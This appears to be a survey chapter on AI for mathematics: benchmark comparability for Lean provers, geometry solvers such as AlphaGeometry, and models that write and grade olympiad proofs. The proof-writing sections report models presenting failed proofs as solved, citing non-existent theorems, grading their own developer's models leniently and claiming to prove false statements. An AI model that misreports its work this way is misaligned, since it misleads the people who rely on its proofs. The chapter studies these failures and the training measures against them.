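The ranking stayed the same, but every score fell by at least eight points from the first column to the last. Restoring difficulty that the original translations had removed caused most of the drop, and withholding answers caused only a few points of it.

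Scores fall further when the system must translate the problem itself. Ospanov and colleagues paired an automatic translator from the Kimina project with Goedel-Prover-V2. On the original test half, the pair produced checked proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but only 49.2% when the translated statement also had to match the contest problem. An AI judge would have missed many of these mismatches. For another translator, Herald, the judge approved 97.5% of the translations, while human experts approved 62.7%.

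Developers may also test provers on different parts of a benchmark. PutnamBench had no agreed split between training and test problems when it appeared, and its co-author Tsoukalas (2024) asked the Lean community to settle on one. He noted that developers were already using miniF2F's validation half for more than evaluation. Hubert and colleagues split PutnamBench themselves, testing AlphaProof on problems from even-numbered years from 1990 onward and using the rest in training. AlphaProof scored 27.9% with 2 TPU-minutes per problem and 56.1% with 500 TPU-days per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3% of the same test problems but 7.0% of the full benchmark, so AlphaProof's percentages aren't directly comparable with Aleph's.

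Budgets are even harder to compare, because attempts, chip-days and dollars can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Counting attempts made sense when a model wrote one proof and Lean checked it once. As a member pointed out in a forum thread with Xue and Zhu (2026), a model that can call Lean, read the errors and revise no longer has a well-defined number of attempts. GPT-5 solved 28 PutnamBench problems in what the leaderboard counts as one attempt, with ten tool calls. Aleph started each problem once per run but called Lean 2,538 times on average. The cost in dollars is a better guide for a buyer, although it depends on prices as well as on the prover's ability.

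### Harder formal tests

Newer benchmarks use problems that require more than contest methods. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects hard theorems that mostly need only Mathlib's existing definitions and preferably have a published proof in ordinary language. Comparator checks the submissions, and Axiom Math's prover leads with 264 solved. *AutoformBench* (2026) requires systems to build missing parts of the library. If a system reports failure before using 10% of its budget, it automatically receives a message to keep working.

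Manrique and colleagues designed SqueezeBench so that a problem can still serve as a test after it has been solved. One of its ten problems asks for the shortest ruler with n marks on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. With four marks the shortest length is 6, with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. No formula gives the answer for every n, so the benchmark keeps the best proved lower and upper bounds, which for 28 marks are 536 and 585. A new bound must be better for at least one n and worse for none, and later bounds must then improve on it.

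Systems based on Anthropic's Opus 5 improved all 20 starting bounds within an hour each, but did not go beyond published results. Systems based on two newer models then improved 19 of those bounds further. The benchmark has no maximum score, but it can still stop distinguishing between provers if none of them can improve a bound.

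## Solving geometry problems and choosing a fair baseline

Programs were proving geometry theorems in the 1950s, so a neural network's score on olympiad geometry is hard to interpret without knowing how well older methods do on the same problems. In January 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems, while the best earlier method in its published comparison solved 10. By April other researchers had solved 15 with that earlier method on a laptop. In December 2025 a program that added points to the figure at random also solved 25.

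### Turning a figure into equations

One of the older approaches replaces geometry with algebra. Take the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram ABCD bisect each other. Put A at (0, 0), B at (a, 0) and D at (b, c), so that C is at (a + b, c). Let the diagonals AC and BD meet at E = (x, y). Because E lies on both diagonals, two expressions must equal zero:

h₁ = cx − (a + b)y and h₂ = c(x − a) − (b − a)y.

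Both diagonals have their midpoint at ((a + b)/2, c/2), so we need to show that E is at that point. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ removes x and leaves a(c − 2y) = 0, so y = c/2 if a is not zero. Substituting this into h₁ = 0 gives x = (a + b)/2 if c is not zero. Both conditions hold in any parallelogram, because a = 0 would put A and B in the same place and c = 0 would put all four corners on one line.

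The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a general version of this procedure in 1978. Wu's method puts the unknowns in order and combines the equations until each one introduces a single new unknown. It then uses the equations in reverse order to remove the unknowns from the conclusion. If nothing is left, the theorem is true, except possibly in degenerate cases such as a = 0, which the method identifies.

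The other main algebraic method uses a Gröbner basis, a rewritten set of equations that makes it possible to test by division whether a conclusion is a combination of the hypotheses. In the example, the combination for x is

ac(2x − a − b) = (a − b)h₁ + (a + b)h₂.

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the right-hand side. Since h₁ and h₂ are zero and ac is not, 2x must equal a + b. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such identities as certificates. Ordinary algebra software finds the multipliers, and Lean checks the result.

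Algebraic methods can decide any theorem whose hypotheses and conclusion are equations, but only with enough time and memory. Olympiad problems can produce enormous polynomials, and a reader learns little from the resulting proofs about why the theorem is true.

### Applying rules until nothing new follows

A deduction engine works more like a student. It starts with the given facts and applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one" until it finds nothing new. In the parallelogram, the parallel sides give two pairs of equal angles along the diagonal BD. Triangles ABD and CDB therefore have the same angles and share side BD, so they are congruent and AB = CD. Triangles ABE and CDE are then congruent too, so AE = CE and BE = DE.

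Such rules cope poorly with long chains of angles and ratios. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues added an algebraic part to the engine they built for AlphaGeometry. It records an angle as the difference between the directions of two lines, and a ratio as the difference between two logarithms, so that many geometric facts become linear equations. Suppose four segments have lengths p, q, r and s, with p/q = q/r and p/s = s/r. Taking logarithms gives

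log p + log r = 2 log q and log p + log r = 2 log s,

so q = s. The engine finds such results by Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving linear equations, and passes them back to the rules. The two parts take turns until neither finds anything more, usually within seconds and at most within a few minutes.

Unlike Wu's method, the engine isn't guaranteed to prove a true theorem. When it fails, it's most often because the proof needs a point that isn't in the figure.

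### How AlphaGeometry adds points

Adding a point, line or circle in this way is called an auxiliary construction. To prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, AlphaGeometry adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have matching sides, so their angles match. In harder problems there are endless points to choose from, and most are useless.

AlphaGeometry uses a language model with 151 million parameters to choose constructions. The deduction engine runs first, and if it stalls, the model proposes a construction and the engine runs again on the larger figure. The search keeps up to 512 sequences of constructions at a time and extends them for up to 16 rounds. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a proof invalid, because the engine does all the deducing.

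Few formal geometry proofs were available to train such a model, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. A program drew nearly a billion random figures, and the engine deduced everything it could from each. For every conclusion, the program traced the proof back to the facts it depended on. Some of those facts concerned points that the theorem's statement did not need.

For example, suppose two altitudes of a triangle ABC meet at H, with their feet at D and E, and the engine proves that HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses D and E, but the theorem can be stated without them. The program therefore moves D and E from the statement into the proof, where they become auxiliary constructions for the model to learn from.

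This process ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced about 500 million examples, of which 100 million remained after duplicates were removed. Trinh and colleagues trained the model on all 100 million, and then on the 9 million that included auxiliary constructions. They found none of the 30 test problems in the synthetic data.

### The 30-problem test

The test, called IMO-AG-30, draws on IMO papers from 2000 to 2022. Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with older methods and with versions of their own system.

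| Method | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Full-angle method, an older set of rules for angles | 2 |
| Gröbner bases | 4 |
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| Deduction rules with human heuristics | 9 |
| Wu's method | 10 |
| Rule engine with algebraic reasoning | 14 |
| The same engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| The same engine, with human heuristics | 18 |
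| AlphaGeometry without training on the full 100 million examples | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second stage of training | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Adding algebraic reasoning to the rules raised the score from 7 to 14, and the language model added 11 more. The fairest baseline was the engine with human heuristics, which are fixed patterns for adding points to a diagram. Trinh and colleagues ran this baseline on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computation. They allowed the algebraic methods up to 48 hours per problem.

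The gap was smaller on an easier set of 231 textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and famous theorems. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of them, the engine with heuristics 92.2% and Wu's method 75%. Nearly 20 of these problems appeared in the synthetic training data.

The 30 problems are only part of the IMO's geometry from those years. Trinh and colleagues set aside combinatorial geometry problems, and AlphaGeometry's specialized language could express 75% of the rest. It could not express geometric inequalities, for example. People translated each of the 30 problems into that language by hand.

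Contestants can earn partial credit, so Trinh and colleagues divided each student's mark out of 7 by 7 to compare students with programs. A student who scored 4 counted as having solved 0.57 of a problem, while a program got either 1 or 0. On this scale, the average gold medallist solved 25.9 problems, the average silver medallist 22.9, the average bronze medallist 19.3 and the average contestant 15.2. These figures indicate how hard the problems are, but averaging 25.9 on selected geometry problems is not the same as winning a gold medal, which also requires algebra, number theory and combinatorics.

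### Running Wu's method again

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, repeated the Wu baseline. They translated the problems by hand for JGEX, an existing geometry program that includes Wu's method, and ran the program on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Wu's method solved 15 of the 30 problems, compared with 10 in the earlier baseline. JGEX could not express four of the problems, so the method attempted only 26.

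It solved 14 of them within five seconds each and took three minutes on the other. On the problems it failed, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes. The original 48-hour limit is therefore less of an advantage than it looks, since extra time doesn't help a program that has run out of memory.

Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's rule engine, counting a problem as solved if either one succeeded. Without a neural network, and within five minutes per problem, the two methods solved 21 problems, including seven that the engine alone had missed. That total is four below AlphaGeometry's and, despite the paper's title, closer to the average for bronze medallists than for silver medallists.

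Wu's method also solved two of the five problems AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, one from 2008 and one from 2021. Together the two systems solved 27, above the gold medallists' average. Combining them makes sense because they fail on different problems, although the combined score is less informative about either method.

Sinha and colleagues don't explain the rise from 10 to 15. Trinh and colleagues also cited JGEX as their implementation, so a plausible cause is how each team entered the problems. The Gröbner score of 4 out of 30 may also be too low. Sinha and colleagues cite a master's thesis in which Peter Novotný used Gröbner bases to prove 11 of 17 IMO geometry problems from 1984 to 2003, although the problems were different and he added the non-degeneracy conditions by hand.

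### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO, uses a broader language than the original system. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, added ways to ask for an unknown angle or ratio, state linear equations between lengths or angles, and describe moving points. With these additions, the language could express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%.

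The new engine can also handle two names for the same point, which allows a common olympiad trick. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to start with the point X′ where a meets the circle and show that X′ lies on b. Two distinct lines cross only once, so X′ and X are the same point.

Chervonyi and colleagues also made the engine over 300 times faster, cutting its average time on 25 hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. They trained larger Gemini-based models on about 300 million synthetic theorems. They ran several searches in parallel with different settings and shared the proved facts among them.

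The system solved all 30 problems in the older test. It solved 42 of the 50 in a fuller test, which turned 45 IMO problems into 50 formal ones. On the same test, the first AlphaGeometry solved 27 and gold medallists averaged 40.9. Six of the system's eight misses were problems that its language could not express. It also solved 20 in a set of 30 of the hardest problems that experts had shortlisted for the IMO but never used.

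Much of this performance depended on trying many constructions. When the model gave only its single most likely suggestion, the system solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed an auxiliary construction. With 32 varied suggestions but no further search, it solved 9. The rest required a search over sequences of constructions, so a simpler source of suggestions might also work if the search were large enough.

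### Random points and simple heuristics

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility with HAGeo, a system that uses no neural network. HAGeo runs its engine up to 4,096 times per problem and adds points in six rounds before each run. With points chosen at random, it solved 25 of the 30 problems.

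It solved 28 when it favoured points with useful properties. The program calculates the coordinates of the figure and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that falls on an existing circle. In a triangle ABC whose altitudes meet at H, for instance, the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides. A numerical coincidence suggests a point worth adding, but it isn't a proof, so the engine still has to deduce everything.

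This result shows that the 11 problems AlphaGeometry gained from its model are a poor measure of what the model had learned. The relevant control is the same engine with a good method of adding points that takes little compute, but the 18-problem baseline relied on fixed patterns and a slow engine. The result doesn't show that the model was no better than chance, because the two systems used different engines. HAGeo's engine averaged 1.75 seconds on the 30 problems, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, so it could try far more constructions in the same time. Its rules also allowed identical points, which AlphaGeometry's did not.

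Duan and colleagues also built a larger test of 409 problems with human ratings of difficulty. With 2,048 attempts per problem, random points solved 204 and the heuristics 263, compared with 177 for AlphaGeometry. With 8,192 attempts, the heuristics solved 287. They solved only 9 of the 65 hardest problems, but AlphaGeometry solved just 2.

### What a trained model still adds

TongGeometry, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, provides the strongest evidence that learning helps. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, trained one model to propose constructions and another to estimate how many steps remained. On the 30-problem test, their engine solved 18 problems alone, 28 with the first model and all 30 with both. On 225 other olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 101, AlphaGeometry solved 102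 and the full TongGeometry system solved 183.

Two things weaken this evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not test random or heuristic points with their engine, so some of the 82 extra problems might have been solvable without learning. They also took the 225 problems from the same collection they had used to guide the generation of training theorems, although none of the problems appeared in the training data.

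In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that specialized training helped more than general ability. Their engine alone solved 16 of the 30 problems. When they used GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose points, the score rose only to 17, but a smaller model trained on 100,000 synthetic problems raised it to 22. They did not test random points either.

*GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It tested the same engine with HAGeo's heuristics and, separately, with a trained model. The heuristics solved 26 of the 30 problems. The model solved 28 when trained on text alone and 29 when it also learned from diagrams. On the 409-problem test, with five problems dropped, the heuristics and the text model each solved 270, and the model with diagrams solved 278. In the same paper, AlphaGeometry 2's engine solved 25 of the 30 problems with the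 heuristics, up from 15 without any added points.

On this evidence, replacing good heuristics with a trained model solves two or three more of the 30 problems, rather than 11 more. Even that estimate is rough because, as Zhu and colleagues warn, the two search budgets are not directly comparable. One is a number of engine runs, and the other is a limit on the size of a search tree.

Learning may matter more on the wider 50-problem set, on which Duan and colleagues did not test their heuristics. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language model that proposes constructions and intermediate claims, checks them with an engine, and uses the feedback to guide its next attempt. It solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on only 13,000 examples.

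### Comparing like with like

The table shows how much the conditions varied among systems that faced the same 30 problems.

| System | Source of added points | Solved | Time limit | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | None | 15 | 5 minutes | Laptop | Sinha and colleagues |
| Wu's method and rule engine | None | 21 | 5 minutes | Laptop | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Trained model | 25 | 90 minutes | 246 processor cores, 4 graphics chips | Zhang and colleagues |
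| Euclid-Omni | Trained model | 22 | 90 minutes | Not stated | Li and colleagues |
| HAGeo | Random | 25 | 90 minutes | 64 cores | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | Heuristics | 28 | 90 minutes | 64 cores | Duan and colleagues |
| GenesisGeo | Trained model | 29 | 60 minutes | 64 cores, 8 graphics chips | Zhu and colleagues |
| TongGeometry | Trained models | 30 | 90 minutes (38 at most used) | 32 cores, 1 graphics chip | Zhang and colleagues |
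| AlphaGeometry 2 | Trained models | 30 | Not stated | Google's AI chips, number not stated | Chervonyi and colleagues |

Giving two systems equal time does not make a comparison fair if their hardware differs, and even equal hardware can favour one design. To fit AlphaGeometry onto their 64-core machine with one graphics chip, Duan and colleagues cut the number of sequences it kept from 512 to 16. It solved 177 of their 409 problems. Zhu and colleagues used other settings and a one-hour limit, and report that AlphaGeometry solved 112 problems on nearly the same set. That difference of 65 problems is larger than many of the gaps between rival systems. A developer's own run of an older method is therefore weak evidence unless the developer has tuned the method with some care or someone else has repeated the run.

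The 30 problems are poorly suited to measuring small differences between systems. There are really only 28, because one problem from 2002 and one from 2008 each count twice, and several systems now solve nearly all of them. Duan and colleagues rated the problems' average difficulty at 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.47 for their own larger set.

A count of solved problems is also accurate only if the proofs are correct. Duan and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 from 2020 uses the claim that three points lie on a line without proving it. If they are right, AlphaGeometry's score is 24. They had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand. Shen and colleagues avoid the difficulty by having Lean check every proof. In their system, which combines the two older approaches, a language model plans a geometric argument and passes suitable steps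 to algebra software. Without that software, the system proved 29 of 231 statements, down from 73.

Translation can also change the problem. Shen and colleagues had language models translate 43 past IMO geometry problems into Lean. Their system proved 29 and found counterexamples to the other 14, usually because the translation had left out a condition that a human reader takes for granted. For example, the Lean version of a 2007 problem that begins with a parallelogram allowed all four corners to lie on one line, and in that case the conclusion was false. After experts repaired the 14 statements, the system proved them all.

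## Writing proofs in ordinary language and grading them

In early 2025, models that did well on exams graded only on final answers could hardly write a proof. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had scored 86.7% on the AIME, averaged 0.9 points out of 42 on the USAMO's proofs a month later. On the 2026 USAMO, the best model averaged about 41 points. Between those two USAMOs, developers began using models to grade proofs as well as write them.

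### The 2025 USAMO test

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, first tested models on the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release and added newer models later. Each model attempted each problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each problem independently. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so they wrote their own.

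Problem 1, for example, was to prove that for any positive whole numbers k and d, if n is odd and large enough, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d. The scheme gave 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound, and 1 for showing how large n must be.

The table gives average totals out of 42. The last two columns show the marks that two models gave the same solutions when provided with the marking scheme and a correct solution.

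| Model | Expert graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
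| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

Only one of the bottom seven models' 168 attempts earned full marks, Grok 3's at Problem 1. The top four models earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. Three of those four came out after the exam and could have been trained on its solutions. The sources disagree about whether the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out before or after the exam. Petrov and colleagues count it as an earlier model, but *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the best score by an earlier model as just under 5%, which matches the scores of Grok 3 and the original DeepSeek-R1 rather than Gemini's.

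The most common fault was bad logic, and calculation was rarely the problem. Models made unjustified leaps or claimed that a crucial step was trivial. They also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that don't seem to exist, and all four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the graders could not find.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models almost always presented the problem as solved, and the only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2. This makes their proofs much harder to use, because somebody has to check every one.

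Later models did better on the same exam, but by then its solutions were online. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) included the exam's six problems in IMO-ProofBench, a Google DeepMind set of 60 proof problems. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's model that uses more computation, scored 76.2% on those six but only 11.1% on 18 problems written for the benchmark. Three of the 18 counted as zero because the service failed. The new problems may also be harder, but Google DeepMind's gold-standard model fell only from 69.0% to 61.1%, although the company had used the benchmark while developing that model.

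The 2026 exam was a fresh test. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, GPT-5.4 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro 60.7%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both came out in April 2026, a month after the exam, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can solve new problems.

### Why rewarding answers was not enough

Rewarding a model for correct final answers also rewards lucky guesses, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds that models trained this way are bad at judging proofs and often accept ones with obvious flaws.

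The training can even cause errors, because models get used to putting a final answer in a marked box. On Problem 5 of the USAMO, which asks for all whole numbers k with a certain property, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies. It then reasoned that it should give a single number, and put 2 in the box.

A developer who wants to reward the proof itself needs a grader that can mark thousands of proofs. The simplest choice is an existing model with a marking scheme, but this worked badly in early 2025, as the table shows. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, more than 20 times what the experts gave them. o4-mini was closer overall but favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer, giving o1-pro 12.8 points where the experts gave it 1.2. A model trained on marks like these would learn to write proofs that look convincing but are wrong.

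### Training a grader and a writer

DeepSeek's answer was to train the grader on marks from experts. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of contests and had a model write solutions. Experts scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The grader, which they call a verifier, learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

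1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts mark the verifier's reports too, and trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the reports, as marked by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

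The proof writer learned from the verifier. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score for it, and m is the meta-verifier's mark for the writer's self-assessment. If the proof is worthless and the writer calls it perfect, the reward is 0. If the writer admits the failure and explains it accurately, the reward is 0.24. With a proof worth 0.5, an honest assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of perfection at most 0.50. Only a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns the full 1.

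As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. They gave each proof the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or 1 if no report was confirmed. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

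For the hardest problems, the finished model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs, selects eight of the reports on each, and writes a new version of the proof for each report, which makes 512 revisions per round. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

DeepSeek's experts judged that the model fully solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90. Both exams were public before the model came out. In a cleaner test in December 2025, the Putnam's own graders marked a related DeepSeek model's solutions to that month's exam. The related model used the same search method and scored 86%, which *Beyond Benchmarks* says would have placed it among the top three contestants.

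It isn't clear how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed. NVIDIA's Nemotron system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), was trained with largely the same reward as DeepSeek's but without that part, and it still reached the gold-medal standard in 2026. Separate graders checked Nemotron's proofs, so the model that wrote them had less need to judge its own work.

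### Huang and Yang's pipeline

In July 2025, a few months before DeepSeek's paper, Huang and Yang reported a similar score on the IMO without training a model. Their pipeline uses the same existing model at every step and changes only the prompt.

1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt warns that a right answer with incomplete reasoning counts as a failure, and asks for a proved partial result if the model can't find a full solution.
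2. The model reviews and improves its draft.
3. With a new prompt, it checks the solution step by step and sorts its objections into two kinds. A critical error breaks the argument, as when a solution claims that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. (Try 5 > 4 and 3 > 1.) A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument, so the model assumes the step and checks what follows.
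4. Optionally, it reviews the objections and deletes any that are mistaken.
5. It corrects the solution, or rewrites a passage that the check misread, and goes back to step 3.
6. It accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO and failed Problem 6, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. Those five solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. (The paper gives the score as about 85.7%, but it is 83.3%.) In MathArena's test without the pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok 4 scored 21.4% and GPT-5 scored 38.1%, even though each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and submitted the one it judged best.

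In the first version of the paper, Huang and Yang prompted Gemini to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. Critics can fairly object to these hints, because choosing a method is part of solving a problem. Huang and Yang argued that such general hints only shorten the search, and they later solved both problems without them, using more computation.

The pipeline can require a lot of computation. When Luong and colleagues tested it, they allowed up to 100 runs per problem, each with up to 30 rounds of checking and correction. The IMO score also depends on Huang and Yang's own judgement of the proofs, which they published in full. They describe their verifier as quite reliable but have no figures for its accuracy.

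Independent tests of the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mixed results. On a 2025 contest for university students, MathArena's graders gave the pipeline 94.5% and Gemini alone 57.7%. On the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, the pipeline scored only 24.8% and Gemini alone 17.6%. On the 18 new problems in that set, the pipeline earned about 22 of 126 points and Gemini alone about 20. Repeated checking probably helps most when the model already has the main idea and needs to repair the details.

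### A plausible proof worth 0 out of 7

One problem in IMO-ProofBench concerns positive numbers x, y, z and t for which

2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt.

The task is to prove that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt. One model started from a standard inequality about averages, which correctly gives

x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4).

It substituted this into the given condition and concluded that

8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt.

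If that were true, xyzt could be at most 16, and the result would follow in one more line. But the model had established only that 2(x + y + z + t) was at least as large as each of two quantities, which doesn't determine which of the two is larger. When x = 81 and y = z = t = 1, the condition holds because 168 ≥ 81, but the model's conclusion becomes 24 ≥ 81.

The statement is true. Let S be the sum of the four numbers. Then the sum of their squares is at least S²/4. If S is at least 8, then S²/4 ≥ 2S ≥ xyzt. If S is less than 8, then xyzt is at most (S/4)⁴, which is less than S²/4. The model's argument contains neither case, and the human grader gave it 0 out of 7.

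Google DeepMind's automatic grader, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the bad step and accepted it. On a geometry problem it made the opposite mistake, giving 0 to a solution that the human grader gave 6. The solution used an unexpected method and left one condition out of its main lemma, but the condition was easy to supply and the rest was complete.

### How accurate the graders are

Despite such mistakes, this grader's average marks for 14 models had a correlation with the experts' marks of 0.96 on IMO-ProofBench's basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Each average covers 30 problems, so many individual errors cancel out. A grader can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable on a single proof.

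Luong and colleagues used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with human marks, to measure how well models grade proofs. Models had to sort each proof into one of four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution or marking scheme. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time.

When a grader is used for training or for choosing which proof to submit, its worst error is passing a flawed proof. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, counted these errors for three cheap open-weight models on the same 1,000 proofs, this time with a reference solution. Human graders had given about 341 of the proofs 6 or 7 points, which counted as a pass. When two of the three models had to agree, they passed about 418 proofs, including 107 that the humans had failed. When all three had to agree, they passed about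 310, including 45 (one in seven) that the humans had failed. The stricter rule also rejected more of the proofs that the humans had passed, about 76 instead of 30.

Cheap graders can be as good as expensive ones at this task. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, at about a hundredth of Opus's price per proof. A useless grader that failed every proof would still have agreed 71.5% of the time.

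Human marks vary too. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test cases by planting errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO. Two experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert marks.

The best AI graders of 2026 look much better. On that year's USAMO, GPT-5.4's marks for three models were all within a percentage point of the final human-reviewed scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient, giving 66.1% to Claude Opus 4.6, whose final score was 47.0%. These figures may overstate the graders' accuracy, because the human reviewers started from the automatic marks and might have missed the same errors.

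A panel of models can give flawed proofs too much credit, as happened at the 2026 IMO. Nemotron accepted a proof only if it passed all 16 checks, and a separate group of models marked its work afterwards. Both the checks and the later marking put its total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. Moshkov and colleagues traced the difference to Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models had given too much credit to flawed proofs. The official graders awarded each of those proofs one point.

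Repeated checks help only if they fail independently. If a verifier misses a flaw 30% of the time at random, five checks will all miss it about one time in 400. If the verifier always misses that kind of flaw, repeating the check won't catch it.

### Prose or formal proof

Lean's checks don't have this weakness. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025), a mathematician who advises the organisation behind Lean, points out that small chances of error add up over a long argument. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody goes back to fix them, but Huang and Yang's pipeline and DeepSeek's search both go back to fix mistakes.

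His other argument is harder to answer. If an AI system writes 100 research papers a day and 99 are correct, a mathematician who doesn't know which one is wrong can't build on any of them without checking it. Kontorovich would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs. The evidence from 2026 supports him. Most leading models claimed to prove false statements when asked to in *Beyond Benchmarks*, and Nemotron's graders shared a blind spot.

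Proofs in prose can cover more mathematics than proofs in Lean. Kontorovich acknowledged in September 2025 that Lean's library lacked the definitions needed to state most of the theorems he cared about. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 could prove only 17% of 41 recent research results in Lean, although it had earned nearly full marks on the USAMO in prose. The two tests differ greatly in difficulty, and a single Lean proof might need thousands of lines. Specialized provers such as Axiom Math's have since proved hundreds of hard theorems, so the 17% reflects what a general model could do on a modest budget, not the limit of formal methods.

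Huang and Yang also value prose proofs because mathematicians can read them, criticize them and reuse their ideas. But models differ in how clearly they write. The graders of the 2026 USAMO found that GPT-5.4's proofs were clear and well organized, while Qwen3.5-397B's often left out important details and GLM 5's were long and hard to follow.

Both ordinary-language proofs and Lean proofs can work for olympiad problems. In 2025, systems of each kind solved five of the six IMO problems, and a person can check a proof of a few pages. The case for Lean is much stronger when a proof is too long for a person to check or when other work will depend on it, provided that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

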